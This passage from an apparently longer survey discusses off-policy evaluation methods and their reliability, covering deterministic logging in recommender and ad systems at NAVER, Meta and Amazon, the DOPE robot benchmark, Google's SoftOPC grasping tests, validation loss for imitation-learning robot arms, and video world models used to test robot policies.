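Most recommendation and advertising systems score every candidate and show the highest-scoring one. Few have exploration traffic like Adyen's, so their logs are *deterministic*, meaning that only one action was possible in any given context. To estimate the value of a different action, an analyst has to find another source of randomness or rely on a model.

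### Why the weights break down

Under deterministic logging, the item shown has a propensity of 1 and every other item has a propensity of 0. The importance weight of an item that was never shown is undefined because its formula divides by zero. When the target policy is also deterministic, each logged record has a weight of 1 if the two policies pick the same item and 0 if they differ.

Suppose the news site logs 1,000 visits with 53 clicks, and a new policy would change the story on 300 of them. The 700 unchanged visits had 40 clicks. Importance sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.040 clicks per visit, however good the 300 new choices are. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this estimate can never exceed the logging policy's value, here 0.053.

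In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) build weights from users' clicks, which vary even when the system makes no random choices. A user may click any item in a ranked list, so each item has some probability of a click under both policies. The probability under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one replaces the usual weight. In their example, an item has a 20% chance of a click under the old policy and 48% under the new one, so a purchase after a click on it counts 2.4 times.

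The method works if what users do after a click depends only on the item they clicked, and if every item that could get clicks under the new policy could also get them under the old one. The analyst also needs a model of how often people would click when items appear in orders the system never showed. Tanaka and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on a video app's viewing data with simulated clicks, but not on a live system.

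### NAVER's ad auctions

The South Korean internet company NAVER runs auctions in which the ad with the highest score wins the slot. The score is typically the advertiser's bid multiplied by a predicted click rate. The auction is deterministic, but the competition varies, so the same score may win one auction and lose the next. Yeom and colleagues use this variation to build approximate propensities:

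1. Find the *market price* in each auction, which is the highest score among the competing ads.
2. Divide the range of scores into intervals and estimate how often the market price falls in each.
3. For each interval, calculate the probability that the market price falls there, given that it does not fall in a lower one. This is the approximate propensity of an ad whose score is in that interval.
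4. Divide each logged ad's approximate propensity under the new policy by the one under the old policy to get its weight.
5. Cap the weights at their 99th percentile and self-normalize.

Suppose the market price falls in the lowest of four intervals 40% of the time, and in the next three 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. An ad in the second interval has an approximate propensity of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and one in the third has 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If a new click model moves an ad from the second interval to the third, each of its clicks counts as about 1.33 clicks.

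The approximate propensity and the probability of winning can move in opposite directions. If the four percentages were 50, 10, 10 and 30, moving an ad from the first interval to the second would improve its chance of winning but lower its approximate propensity from 0.5 to 0.2. Its clicks would then count for less, although the new policy would show it more often. The method also doesn't account for how market prices vary with the user and the type of ad, and it has no records for ads that never won.

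Yeom and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the results of a two-week A/B test of two click models. For the baseline, they calculated propensities by fitting a standard probability distribution, such as a normal or gamma, to the competing bids.

| | Baseline | NAVER's method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of the daily uplift | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Correlation with the daily uplift | 0.575 | 0.653 |
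| Root mean squared error, in percentage points | 1.187 | 1.197 |

The figures in the first row are consistent with 11 and 13 correct days out of 14, so the new method's advantage would be only two days. With 14 days, the 95% intervals for the correlations are about 0.06 to 0.85 and 0.19 to 0.88, too wide to show which method is better. The difference in error could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.98).

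A method can get the direction right more often and still have a slightly larger error, because an estimate with the right sign can be further from the true value than one with the wrong sign. If the true uplift on some day is 0.2 points, an estimate of −0.2 has the wrong sign but is off by only 0.4 points. An estimate of 1.4 has the right sign but is off by 1.2 points, so its squared error is nine times as large.

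More importantly, this was one comparison of two models, observed on 14 days. If one model was ahead on 13 of them, always naming that model as the winner would also have scored 92.9%. In a simulation with six other bidding strategies, both methods got every direction right, but all six strategies had click rates 35% to 42% above the logged strategy's, so always predicting an improvement would have done equally well. The new method's error was much lower than the baseline's (4.9 points against 25.6). The correlation between its estimates and the true uplifts was −0.11, though several of the strategies were too similar for their order to mean much.

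NAVER now uses the estimates to decide which models get an A/B test. It kept one candidate out of testing because its estimate was low, so nobody knows whether that estimate was a false negative.

Competition can also change after a new model goes live. At Meta, all the groups in an A/B test draw on the same advertising budgets, so the ads that one model shows affect what is left for the others. *Impression Share Prediction* (Malmir, Nassif and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to predict how a new model will divide impressions among types of ads, such as those aimed at clicks or video views. In the first hour after an unfamiliar model appeared, the simpler predictor did 20.5% worse than assuming the historical average, while one that also used the previous two hours of budget data did 22.1% better.

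### Estimated weights and reward models at Meta

Another option is to compare similar users who saw different ads. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, train a classifier to estimate which policy produced a given pairing of user and ad. If the classifier assigns a probability of 60% to a candidate policy and 20% to the production log, the pairing gets a weight of 3. The researchers use these weights to do importance sampling and to make a reward model more accurate on the ads the candidates would choose.

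They then compared the estimates with live click rates for five candidates and the production policy, repeating the analysis on 50 random subsamples of the data:

| Method | Picked the best candidate | Regret, in clicks per 1,000 impressions | Average error in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 24% | 8.1 | 4.1% |
| Direct method, ordinary reward model | 36% | 2.7 | 14.1% |
| Direct method, weighted reward model | 40% | 2.4 | 11.6% |
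| Doubly robust, weighted reward model | 44% | 2.3 | 2.0% |

Picking at random would find the best policy 20% of the time. Importance sampling estimated the policies' values fairly accurately but was barely better than chance at finding the best one. The direct method had much larger errors but was better at choosing, probably because many of its errors were common to all the policies and did not affect their order. Even the best method chose the wrong policy more than half the time. The top two candidates were nearly tied, and one reward model reversed their order in 24 of the 50 subsamples.

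More data would not remove the error caused by pairings that the production system almost never makes. The paper proposes trusting the offline choice only if the log is large enough and twice the largest share of such pairings is below the acceptable regret. To keep regret under 2 clicks per 1,000 impressions, that share would have to be below 0.1%. In the paper's simulator, the share averaged about 12% even when the policies were similar, so a team following this rule would send nearly every set of candidates to an A/B test.

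### Films to watch next

In *Comparing Offline and Online Evaluation Results of Recommender Systems* (2018), Rehorek, Biza and colleagues tried replay, which had worked on Yahoo's random log, on a log with no random group. Three candidate recommenders each served a small share of users on the streaming service Showmax, suggesting what to watch next. One, called user-kNN, recommends what similar users watched and was nearly identical to the production system. The other two look for similar titles, one judging similarity by their descriptions and the other by who watched them.

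| Recommender | Live click rate | Replay estimate | Matching records |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-kNN | 6.21% | 1.26% | 109,027 |
| Similar descriptions | 5.46% | 5.16% | 12,937 |
| Similar audiences | 3.84% | 3.69% | 9,536 |

Replay ranked the best recommender last, with an estimate about a fifth of its live click rate. Rehorek and colleagues attribute this to the log. User-kNN matched most of the production system's choices, good and bad. The other two recommenders matched only when very different methods chose the same film, which tends to happen when the film is an obvious choice and likely to get a click. They did not correct for this with importance weights because they considered estimating propensities impractical in a system like this.

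Their explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. It implies that replay should overestimate the two recommenders that differ from production, yet both estimates were slightly too low. It also doesn't explain user-kNN's 1.26%. The production system had a live click rate of 6.06% on 168,848 recommendations. If the replayed log was similar, the roughly 60,000 records where user-kNN disagreed with production would need a click rate of about 15% to account for the 1.26%. The replayed log may have covered different traffic or counted clicks differently.

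The researchers propose a different score, which divides the number of records that were both matched and clicked by the number that were matched, clicked or both. User-kNN scored 0.029 and the other two 0.022, so the best recommender came first. But this score favors recommenders that resemble the one in production. A recommender that always chose a different, better film would score zero. Testing three recommenders isn't enough to show how often that matters.

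### When a ranking score estimates value

Researchers commonly evaluate rankings with *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), which adds up the relevance of the items and gives less credit to those further down:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{\text{relevance of the item at rank } i}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

An item gets full credit at rank 1 and half credit at rank 3. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, show that a version of this score is an importance-sampling estimate. Instead of the logarithm, it uses the measured probability that users view each rank, and a logged click gets the weight

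$$\frac{P(\text{view} \mid \text{new rank})}{P(\text{view} \mid \text{old rank})}.$$

If users view rank 1 twice as often as rank 3, a click on an item that moves from rank 3 to rank 1 counts twice. The system doesn't have to randomize, because the randomness comes from how far users scroll. The estimate is unbiased under five assumptions:

- Recommendations in one session don't affect rewards in another.
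- The chance that a user views an item depends only on its rank.
- The reward for an item doesn't depend on the other items shown.
- The expected reward is the item's quality for that user multiplied by the chance of a view.
- Users had some chance of viewing, under the old policy, every item they might view under the new one.

Most papers report *normalized* DCG, which divides each user's score by the highest score any ranking could have earned for that user. This can reverse the order of two policies. In an example from Jeunen and colleagues, each of two users sees one item. The first user's reward is 1 for item A and 0 for item B, and the second's is 1 for A and 2.5 for B. Showing everyone B earns an average of 1.25, compared with 1 for A. After normalization, A scores 1 and 0.4, averaging 0.7, while B scores 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. (The paper's table divides the second user's scores by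 3.5 instead of 2.5, but the order still reverses.) Normalization gives both users equal weight, even though the choice of item changes the second user's reward more.

The researchers then used about a week of data from an A/B test on a short-video platform with over 40 million users. For each day they compared the offline score with the measured reward. These are the correlations for the new policy:

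| Feed and reward | DCG with measured view rates | Normalized DCG |
|---|---|---|
| Main feed, explicit signals such as likes | 0.91 | −0.80 |
| Main feed, implicit signals such as finishing a video | 0.17 | −0.32 |
| "More like this" feed, explicit signals | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| "More like this" feed, implicit signals | 0.88 | −0.77 |

The published p-values imply only six daily data points for the main feed and five for the second feed, so even the correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.99. The ordinary logarithmic formula with uncorrected labels reached 0.86 in the first row. The 0.17 probably reflects a broken assumption. Tapping a video in the main feed takes users to the second feed, so whether they finish one video depends on the others around it.

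The negative correlations for normalized DCG describe changes from day to day, not differences between policies. A long session can collect many likes and still score far below the ideal ranking, so days with more total reward can have lower normalized scores. Comparing policies is more useful, and plain and normalized DCG both identified the better policy in all 20 comparisons. When weights were capped, more of the differences were statistically significant with plain DCG. But all 20 were real improvements, so the test could not reveal any false positives.

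### How often ordinary offline scores pick the better ranking

The largest comparison of this kind comes from Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested 36 offline scores on 114 pairs of product-ranking models. It measured online performance by *interleaving*, which merges two models' rankings into one list and compares how many purchases each model contributes. Interleaving is far more sensitive than an A/B test, but it measures which model customers prefer within a shared list, not how much they would buy if Amazon deployed either one.

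The best scores identified the better model in 93.9% of all pairs, and in 97.0% (95% interval 91.6% to 99.0%) of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference online. Normalized DCG was among these scores, despite its theoretical flaw. The flaw has no effect when a search leads to the purchase of one product, because the ideal DCG with yes-or-no purchase labels is then 1 and normalization doesn't change the score.

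The choice of label mattered much more than the choice of formula. The best scores used what customers bought after each search. When the researchers instead used each product's estimated probability of purchase, with a correction meant to remove bias from its position on the page, agreement on the significant pairs fell to between 66% and 78%. Averaging over customers in this way may have discarded information about what each one wanted.

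Amazon's scores and its online measure were both based on purchases. Scores agree less reliably with online results when the two measure different things. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025), the online shop OTTO divided its users among five versions of a recommender and recorded about 26.5 million impressions. Versions with higher *recall*, the share of relevant items that appear in the top 20, had higher click rates but lower conversion rates.

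An offline score can also stop predicting online results as the models change. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with full A/B tests of 20 candidate models, run in two phases. The correlation between one offline score and one online measure was positive in one phase and negative in the other.

Pinterest found that offline replay was more accurate for outcomes the policy controls more directly. In *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026), the policy decides when to search for shopping content to show a user. Replay predicted almost exactly how often this search would run and how many impressions would result. It reliably predicted only the direction of changes in clicks, which also depend on later ranking stages, and it gave only a rough trend for outcomes over a whole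 session.

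## Robot control benchmarks and grasping tests at Google

Testing a robot is slow because somebody has to supervise each trial and reset the objects. Accurate estimates from logged data would save a lot of work, but robot logs rarely have the properties that made the estimates at Yahoo and Bing accurate.

### Why importance sampling rarely suits robots

A robot's action is usually a set of continuous values, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, whereas a recommender picks from a list. Many robot policies are also deterministic. A logged action will almost never exactly match the one such a policy would choose, so almost every importance weight is zero.

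The usual workaround is to treat the target policy as if it added a little random noise to its actions. The weight then becomes a ratio of probability densities, which can be enormous. Suppose a robot has six motors, and the logging policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each command. The target policy sends the same commands without noise, and the analyst gives it artificial noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean squared weight is about 7.09 for one motor and 7.09⁶, or about 127,000, for all six. For just one step of an episode, a million logged decisions would be about as informative as eight from the target policy, even though the two policies aim for identical movements.

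The propensities are often unknown too, because many logs come from human operators or hand-written controllers. Cameras also rule out fitting a model of the environment, because the model would have to predict future images, and one color frame of 472 × 472 pixels contains about 670,000 numbers. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, therefore looked for a method that uses neither importance weights nor an environment model. Fitted Q evaluation uses neither, but it can amplify its own errors from one round to the next.

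### The DOPE benchmark

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) introduced DOPE to compare estimators on robot-like control tasks. The tasks are simulated, so the researchers could find each target policy's true value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes. The logs contain no propensities, so methods that need them have to estimate them from the recorded actions.

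One half of the benchmark has nine tasks, from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 21 controls run. Its logs come from policies that were still learning, so they include both good and bad behavior. Fu and colleagues then trained the target policies on these same logs, which keeps the distribution shift small. These are the median results across the nine tasks:

| Estimator | Absolute error | Spearman correlation | Regret@5 |
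|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise, self-normalized importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| State weighting | 31.4 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, standard | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, distributional | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Fitted model of the environment | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.995, so no policy can have a value above 200. Regret is given as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. The distributional version of fitted Q evaluation predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only their average.

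The fitted model did best on all three measures, whereas Voloshin and colleagues had found such models among the worst direct methods in high-dimensional environments. The results probably differ because DOPE describes each situation with 5 to 67 readings, such as joint positions and velocities, while Voloshin's hardest environments used images. The model's design also mattered. The one in the table predicts the parts of the next situation one after another. A version that predicts them all at once had an error of 30.1 and a correlation of 0.64.

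Importance sampling was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it used estimated propensities and because Fu and colleagues added artificial noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to deterministic target policies, as in the six-motor example. Its poor result therefore doesn't show how well it would do with recorded propensities and randomized policies.

The medians also hide large differences between tasks. These are the Spearman correlations for five of them:

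| Task | Importance sampling | Fitted Q evaluation, distributional | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Turning an object with a finger | −0.45 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Humanoid running | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Inserting a ball | −0.72 | 0.63 | −0.33 |
| Inserting a peg | −0.25 | −0.23 | 0.47 |

Importance sampling was the worst of the three at ranking policies in four of these tasks and narrowly the best at humanoid running. The fitted model would have been a good choice for walking but a bad one for inserting a ball. When the model failed, it tended to give all the policies similar values. Fitted Q evaluation tended to fail by greatly overestimating poor policies, which is the more dangerous error if nobody tests the chosen policy before deployment.

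### What happens when the log comes from somewhere else

The other half of DOPE is harder and includes mazes, simulated walking robots and a simulated hand that opens doors and hammers nails. The logs come from sources such as random behavior, human demonstrations and partly trained or expert policies. Fu and colleagues mostly trained the target policies separately. Each walking and hand task has 11 target policies, saved at intervals during training.

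The median Spearman correlation was only 0.21 for fitted Q evaluation, 0.23 for importance sampling and 0.26 for the doubly robust estimator, even though these 11 policies range from random to expert behavior and should be easy to rank. Switching logs removed nearly all of fitted Q evaluation's advantage.

The simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, shows how much depends on the log. The target policies are the same in every row:

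| Source of the log | Error of fitted Q evaluation | Its Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation of importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 1,031 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Mixture of medium and expert policies | 1,014 | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Everything recorded while training a medium policy | 1,003 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Random actions | 938 | −0.11 | −0.24 |

Fitted Q evaluation had its lowest error on the random log, even though its ranking was useless there and good on the expert log. A team that picked an estimator by its absolute error could easily end up with one that can't rank policies. But with only 11 policies, the correlations are imprecise. Their bootstrap standard deviations range from 0.15 to 0.41, so the neighboring rows may not really differ.

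The regrets vary just as much. With an expert's log of the simulated hand moving a ball, fitted Q evaluation selected the worst policy (a regret of 1.00), while importance sampling had a regret of 0.18. With a medium policy's log for a four-legged robot, fitted Q evaluation had a regret of 0.12 and importance sampling 0.61. Fu and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is reliable when the dataset changes.

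Researchers still test new methods on these policies, as in *STITCH-OPE* (2025). Kiyohara and colleagues built a separate benchmark with more varied candidate policies, because DOPE's snapshots from a single training run add no random noise to their actions. Neither benchmark includes a physical robot.

### Google's grasping robot

Irpan and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that reached into a bin of assorted objects, guided by a camera above its shoulder. At each step, the policy chose how to move and rotate the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to stop. The reward for an episode was 1 if the robot grasped any object and 0 otherwise.

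Each policy took the action scored highest by its *Q-function*, a neural network that scores possible actions by how likely they are to lead to a successful grasp. Irpan and colleagues treated this network as a classifier that should give high scores to *feasible* actions and low scores to *catastrophic* ones. They called an action feasible if the best possible policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic otherwise.

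A policy that rarely makes catastrophic choices must succeed fairly often. If an episode has $T$ steps, $\varepsilon$ is the average chance per step of making the first catastrophic choice, and $c$ is the largest chance that bad luck ruins a feasible one, then

$$\text{success rate} \ge 1 - T(\varepsilon + c).$$

With 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.005$, the policy succeeds at least 85% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound falls below zero and gives no information.

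The log doesn't label actions as feasible or catastrophic, but every action in a successful trial must have been feasible. Most actions in a failed trial could have been feasible too, since the robot may have positioned the gripper perfectly and then closed it too early. Statisticians call this *positive-unlabeled* data, and they can estimate a classifier's error on the missing negative class if they know what share of all cases is positive. Irpan and colleagues set that share to 1, because the bound only concerns situations that the robot reached without a catastrophic choice, and an ideal policy would make only feasible choices there.

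This leads to a simple score called SoftOPC:

$$\text{SoftOPC} = \text{average } Q \text{ in successful trials} - \text{average } Q \text{ in all trials}.$$

Each trial counts equally, whatever its length. In Google's log, 40% of the trials succeeded, so the score equals 0.6 times the gap between the Q-function's average value in successful trials and its average in failed ones. Suppose one Q-function averages 0.8 in successful trials and 0.3 in failed ones, and another averages 0.9 and 0.8. The first scores 0.30 and the second 0.06, because the second gives higher values in both kinds of trial but hardly distinguishes good grasps from bad ones.

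A related score, OPC, counts how often the Q-function exceeds a threshold. The analyst chooses the threshold separately for each policy, so a network doesn't score higher just because its values are on a larger scale.

Both scores measure how well the Q-function classifies the logged actions in the situations that the logging policy reached. Neither corrects for distribution shift, so using them to predict performance requires assuming that a Q-function that does well in those situations will also do well in the ones its own policy reaches. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

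### SoftOPC on the real robot

The researchers compared these scores with three older ones. *Temporal-difference error* measures how consistent a Q-function's predictions are from one step to the next. The *sum of advantages* measures how far the Q-function's values for the logged actions fall below its values for the highest-ranked actions. The third is a variant of the second that uses squared errors. A drawback of temporal-difference error is that halving every value of a perfect Q-function increases the error, even though the same action still ranks first and the robot would behave exactly as before.

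In simulation, Irpan and colleagues scored 452 policies trained on 100,000 simulated grasps and 391 trained on 900,000, and measured each one's true success rate over 700 trials. On the physical robot, they scored 15 models using 4,000 recorded grasps, then ran each model for 714 trials on seven sets of objects that did not appear in the recorded grasps. The models' real success rates ranged from 17% to 91%.

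In this table, R² is the share of the variance in success rates that a straight-line fit to the score accounts for:

| Score | R², simulation, training objects | R², simulation, new objects | R², real robot | Spearman, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference error | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Sum of advantages | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| OPC | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| SoftOPC | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

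A team that chose its score by R² in simulation would have picked the sum of advantages, which then failed to predict performance on the robot. This difference is probably real, even with only fifteen models. An R² of 0.91 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95, with a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.98, while the interval for the sum of advantages is about −0.20 to 0.73.

The 714 trials per model also give the real success rates to within about four percentage points. Few of the comparisons at web companies measured outcomes as reliably. The correlation mostly held across different validation datasets.

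But R² depends heavily on how much the candidates differ, and a model that succeeds 17% of the time is easy to tell from one that succeeds 91% of the time. Suppose the 15 success rates were spread evenly over that range. An R² of 0.91 would mean that the score is typically off by the equivalent of six or seven percentage points. If all the candidates succeeded between 80% and 91% of the time, errors of the same size would reduce R² to about 0.2. A team choosing among several good policies near the end of a project would face a similarly narrow range. SoftOPC would still be useful for discarding bad policies.

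SoftOPC also doesn't estimate a policy's value. A score of 0.3 doesn't show whether a policy will succeed 50% or 80% of the time, so engineers would have to run several policies first to learn how scores translate into success rates. The method requires a Q-function for every policy and a task with a single success-or-failure outcome. It can't distinguish a robot that grasps an object in five seconds from one that takes a minute, or measure how many objects a robot crushes.

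SoftOPC also predicts performance less well when chance plays a larger part. In the video game Pong, its R² was 0.36 under normal rules. When the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of taking the new one, R² fell to 0.33 at a 10% repeat rate and 0.16 at 25%. Under these conditions, even a good Q-function has less influence on the outcome.

### Race cars, and simulators corrected with real data

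Kresse (2024), in *Deep Off-Policy Evaluation for Autonomous Racing Cars*, tested conventional estimators on the F1TENTH platform's physical miniature race cars, where each action consists of a steering command and a target speed. Kresse recorded real laps by existing controllers and used them to benchmark more than 20 methods.

Some of the standard methods did badly until Kresse adapted them to the cars. Crashes complicate the estimates by ending some episodes early. Suppose two runs have equal weights and earn 1 point per second, but one crashes after 10 seconds and the other lasts 100. Their average total is 55 points. An estimator that normalizes at each step over only the cars still running would return 100, because it would count 1 point for each of the 100 seconds. Kresse developed a form of step-wise importance sampling that handles episodes of different lengths, proved that it converges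 to the correct value, and found that it clearly outperformed earlier importance-sampling methods on the cars.

A simulator offers another source of information, since engineers can run the target policy in it as often as they like. Its results may be wrong if friction or timing differs from reality. In 2023, Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell proposed a way to use a simulator and a real log together, in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*. Their method is a form of state weighting that splits the weight of each real record into two factors:

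$$\frac{d_\pi^{\text{real}}}{d_{\text{log}}} = \frac{d_\pi^{\text{sim}}}{d_{\text{log}}} \times \frac{d_\pi^{\text{real}}}{d_\pi^{\text{sim}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the share of records with a given situation and action. Suppose a certain grip makes up 5% of the real log and 20% of the target policy's simulated behavior, and would make up 24% of its behavior on the real robot. The first factor is 20/5 = 4, the second is 24/20 = 1.2, and the weight is their product, 4.8. Analysts can learn the first factor directly by comparing simulated records with logged ones. The second is harder to learn because they have no real data from the target policy, but it stays close to 1 if the simulator is good.

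Most of the tests used one simulator as the "real" world and an altered version of it as the imperfect copy. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a physical arm with seven joints, but this provides less hardware evidence than Google's 15 models. The method still depends on the simulated robot reaching the situations the real one would reach.

### Validation loss for robots that imitate people

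Many current robot policies learn by copying human demonstrations. They have no Q-function, and the demonstrations often contain no rewards, so neither SoftOPC nor a standard value estimate is available. Developers instead use *validation loss*, which measures how far a policy's predicted actions are from the actions people took in demonstrations held back from training.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared this approach with 930 trials on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The study covers 82 trained models from four families: ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5. Cowling trained them on between 12 and 200 demonstrations and used 25 others for validation. To put the families on a common scale, Cowling measured the average error of the actions each model would send to the arm. A useful error score should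 have a negative Spearman correlation with success:

| Model family | All models | Models with the same training data | Trials in which the arm never moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | 0.28 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.08 | 47% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.22 | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy, initial pauses removed | −0.48 | 0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, original demonstrations | −0.23 | −0.16 | 96% |

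Models trained on more demonstrations had both lower errors and higher success rates. Cowling found that the number of demonstrations alone would produce correlations about as large as those in the first column, where ACT's is the strongest. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero. Engineers already know how many demonstrations each model was trained on, so the error gave them no further help in choosing between models.

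Error was a worse guide to success when comparing model families. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows was +0.90, so the models with lower errors generally did worse on the robot. Diffusion Policy with the original demonstrations had the lowest error and succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. That failure is stronger evidence than the exact correlation, which means little because five of the 120 possible orderings would give one at least this high and the errors cover different lengths of time for different families.

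The policy failed because the arm usually stayed where it was. The demonstrators always moved eventually, so by doing nothing the policy entered a situation that the validation data didn't cover. Holding still even counted as correct in that data during the pause at the start of a demonstration. When Cowling removed these pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

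Comparing SmolVLA with π0.5 is fairer, because Cowling measured their errors over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11. Their success rates in trials where the arm started moving were also almost equal, at 71% and 73%. Overall, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%, and nearly all of that gap came from SmolVLA failing to start. Across the SmolVLA models, error had a correlation of −0.81 with success in trials where the arm started moving.

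Dimmer lighting than in the demonstrations also contributed to the failures. The original Diffusion Policy models started in only 2 of 50 trials in the dimmer room, compared with 16 of 50 in brighter light. Validation data recorded in the original lighting can't reveal this weakness. The study covers one task on one arm, so these failure rates may not carry over to other robots.

The loss that developers minimize can be even more misleading than the action error. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA are trained to restore demonstrated actions that have been corrupted, and their loss measures how well they do so. This loss rose two- to fivefold on the validation data during training, while the error of their final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through.

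### Measuring errors only where they matter

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, try to improve validation by ignoring unimportant movements. A robot carrying a bottle across a table can take many routes, and a large difference from the demonstrated route may be harmless. A small error while grasping the bottle can ruin the attempt. Their method works in three steps:

1. An AI model watches each demonstration and marks the critical intervals, such as grasping or inserting an object.
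2. The analyst combines the policy's overlapping predictions in the same way as the robot would during a trial.
3. The method compares these with the demonstrated actions inside the critical intervals, allowing for small differences in timing.

Across 27 simulated policies, this score had a Spearman correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary mean squared error. Selecting by this score gave the best policy, while selecting by the ordinary error gave one with a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower. Restricting the ordinary error to the critical intervals strengthened its correlation to −0.78.

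The new score also did better when the policies differed only in how much data they had learned from. Its correlation in that group was −0.70, while the ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90, which means it ranked the policies almost backwards. The new score was less reliable on five tasks missing from the training data, where its correlation was −0.69 and the policy selected with it succeeded 12 percentage points less often than the best one.

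Huang and colleagues also tested four tasks on a physical arm, each once with new objects and once in new surroundings, for eight settings in all. The new score ranked the policies perfectly in four settings, and the ordinary error did so in one. But choosing a policy by the new score gave a better policy than choosing by the ordinary error in only two settings. In the other six, the chosen policies performed equally well.

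Each setting compared only four policies, trained on 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of objects and surroundings. Cowling's results suggest checking whether the score ranks these policies better than the amount of training data does. The simulated tests are more informative here because their policies also differed in design. In two of the physical tasks, different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations, and the correlations were generally weaker. A policy can have a high error simply because it moves in a different style from the person it is compared with.

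Critical intervals wouldn't solve the problem of the motionless arm, because a policy can predict a grasp accurately when shown a person's approach to the object, yet never begin its own approach. Cowling proposes a separate test that would show each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, with the arm at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet compared this test's results with how often real arms start moving.

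## Robot policies tested in learned video simulators

In 2019, Irpan and colleagues ruled out fitting a model of the environment for camera-guided robots, because the model would have to predict whole images. Video generators can now make such predictions, and several groups have trained them on recorded robot data and tested policies inside the generated scenes. The estimates have correlated well with results on real robots, but in some of these tests the policy couldn't react to the generated images. The estimated success rates can also be wrong even when the correlation is high.

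### How a video model evaluates a policy

A *video world model* takes recent camera images and a robot's next actions, and generates the images that should follow. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, treat this as off-policy evaluation, with recordings of earlier robot behavior as the log. A simulated trial works as follows:

1. The policy receives a real starting image and an instruction, such as "put the towel in the basket".
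2. It chooses a short series of actions, known as a *chunk*.
3. The video model generates the images that would follow those actions.
4. The policy uses the latest generated images to choose its next chunk, and the cycle repeats.
5. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (an AI model that can answer questions about images) watches the video and judges whether the robot completed the task.

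The policy's estimated value is the share of simulated trials that succeed. The method needs no propensities and works for deterministic policies. But the video model has to predict what follows the actions the target policy would choose, so it still matters how well the training data cover those actions.

*PiL-World* (2026) matches each batch of generated images to the time taken by one chunk of actions, so the policy gets its next view at the right moment. Many policies also read the robot's joint positions. Some systems calculate these from the commands, which assumes that the arm went where the policy sent it. If a drawer handle blocks the gripper, the policy receives a false position. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its model to predict the joint positions together with the images.

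The judge can also make mistakes. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes running each simulated trial for up to 40 steps and taking the majority of five verdicts from a vision-language model. Voting would cut a 10% error rate to below 1% if the errors were independent, but five verdicts on the same video probably share many of their errors. Voting also can't help if the video itself shows the wrong outcome. In tests by Quevedo and colleagues, GPT-4o rarely judged a failed trial a success, but it recognized only 81% of the successes in videos of real robots. With that judge, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time would score about 65%, even if every generated video were accurate.

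### Closed loops and replayed actions

The procedure above is a *closed loop* because the policy reacts to the images that the video model generates. Other studies *replay* actions recorded during a real trial, so the policy does not receive the generated images.

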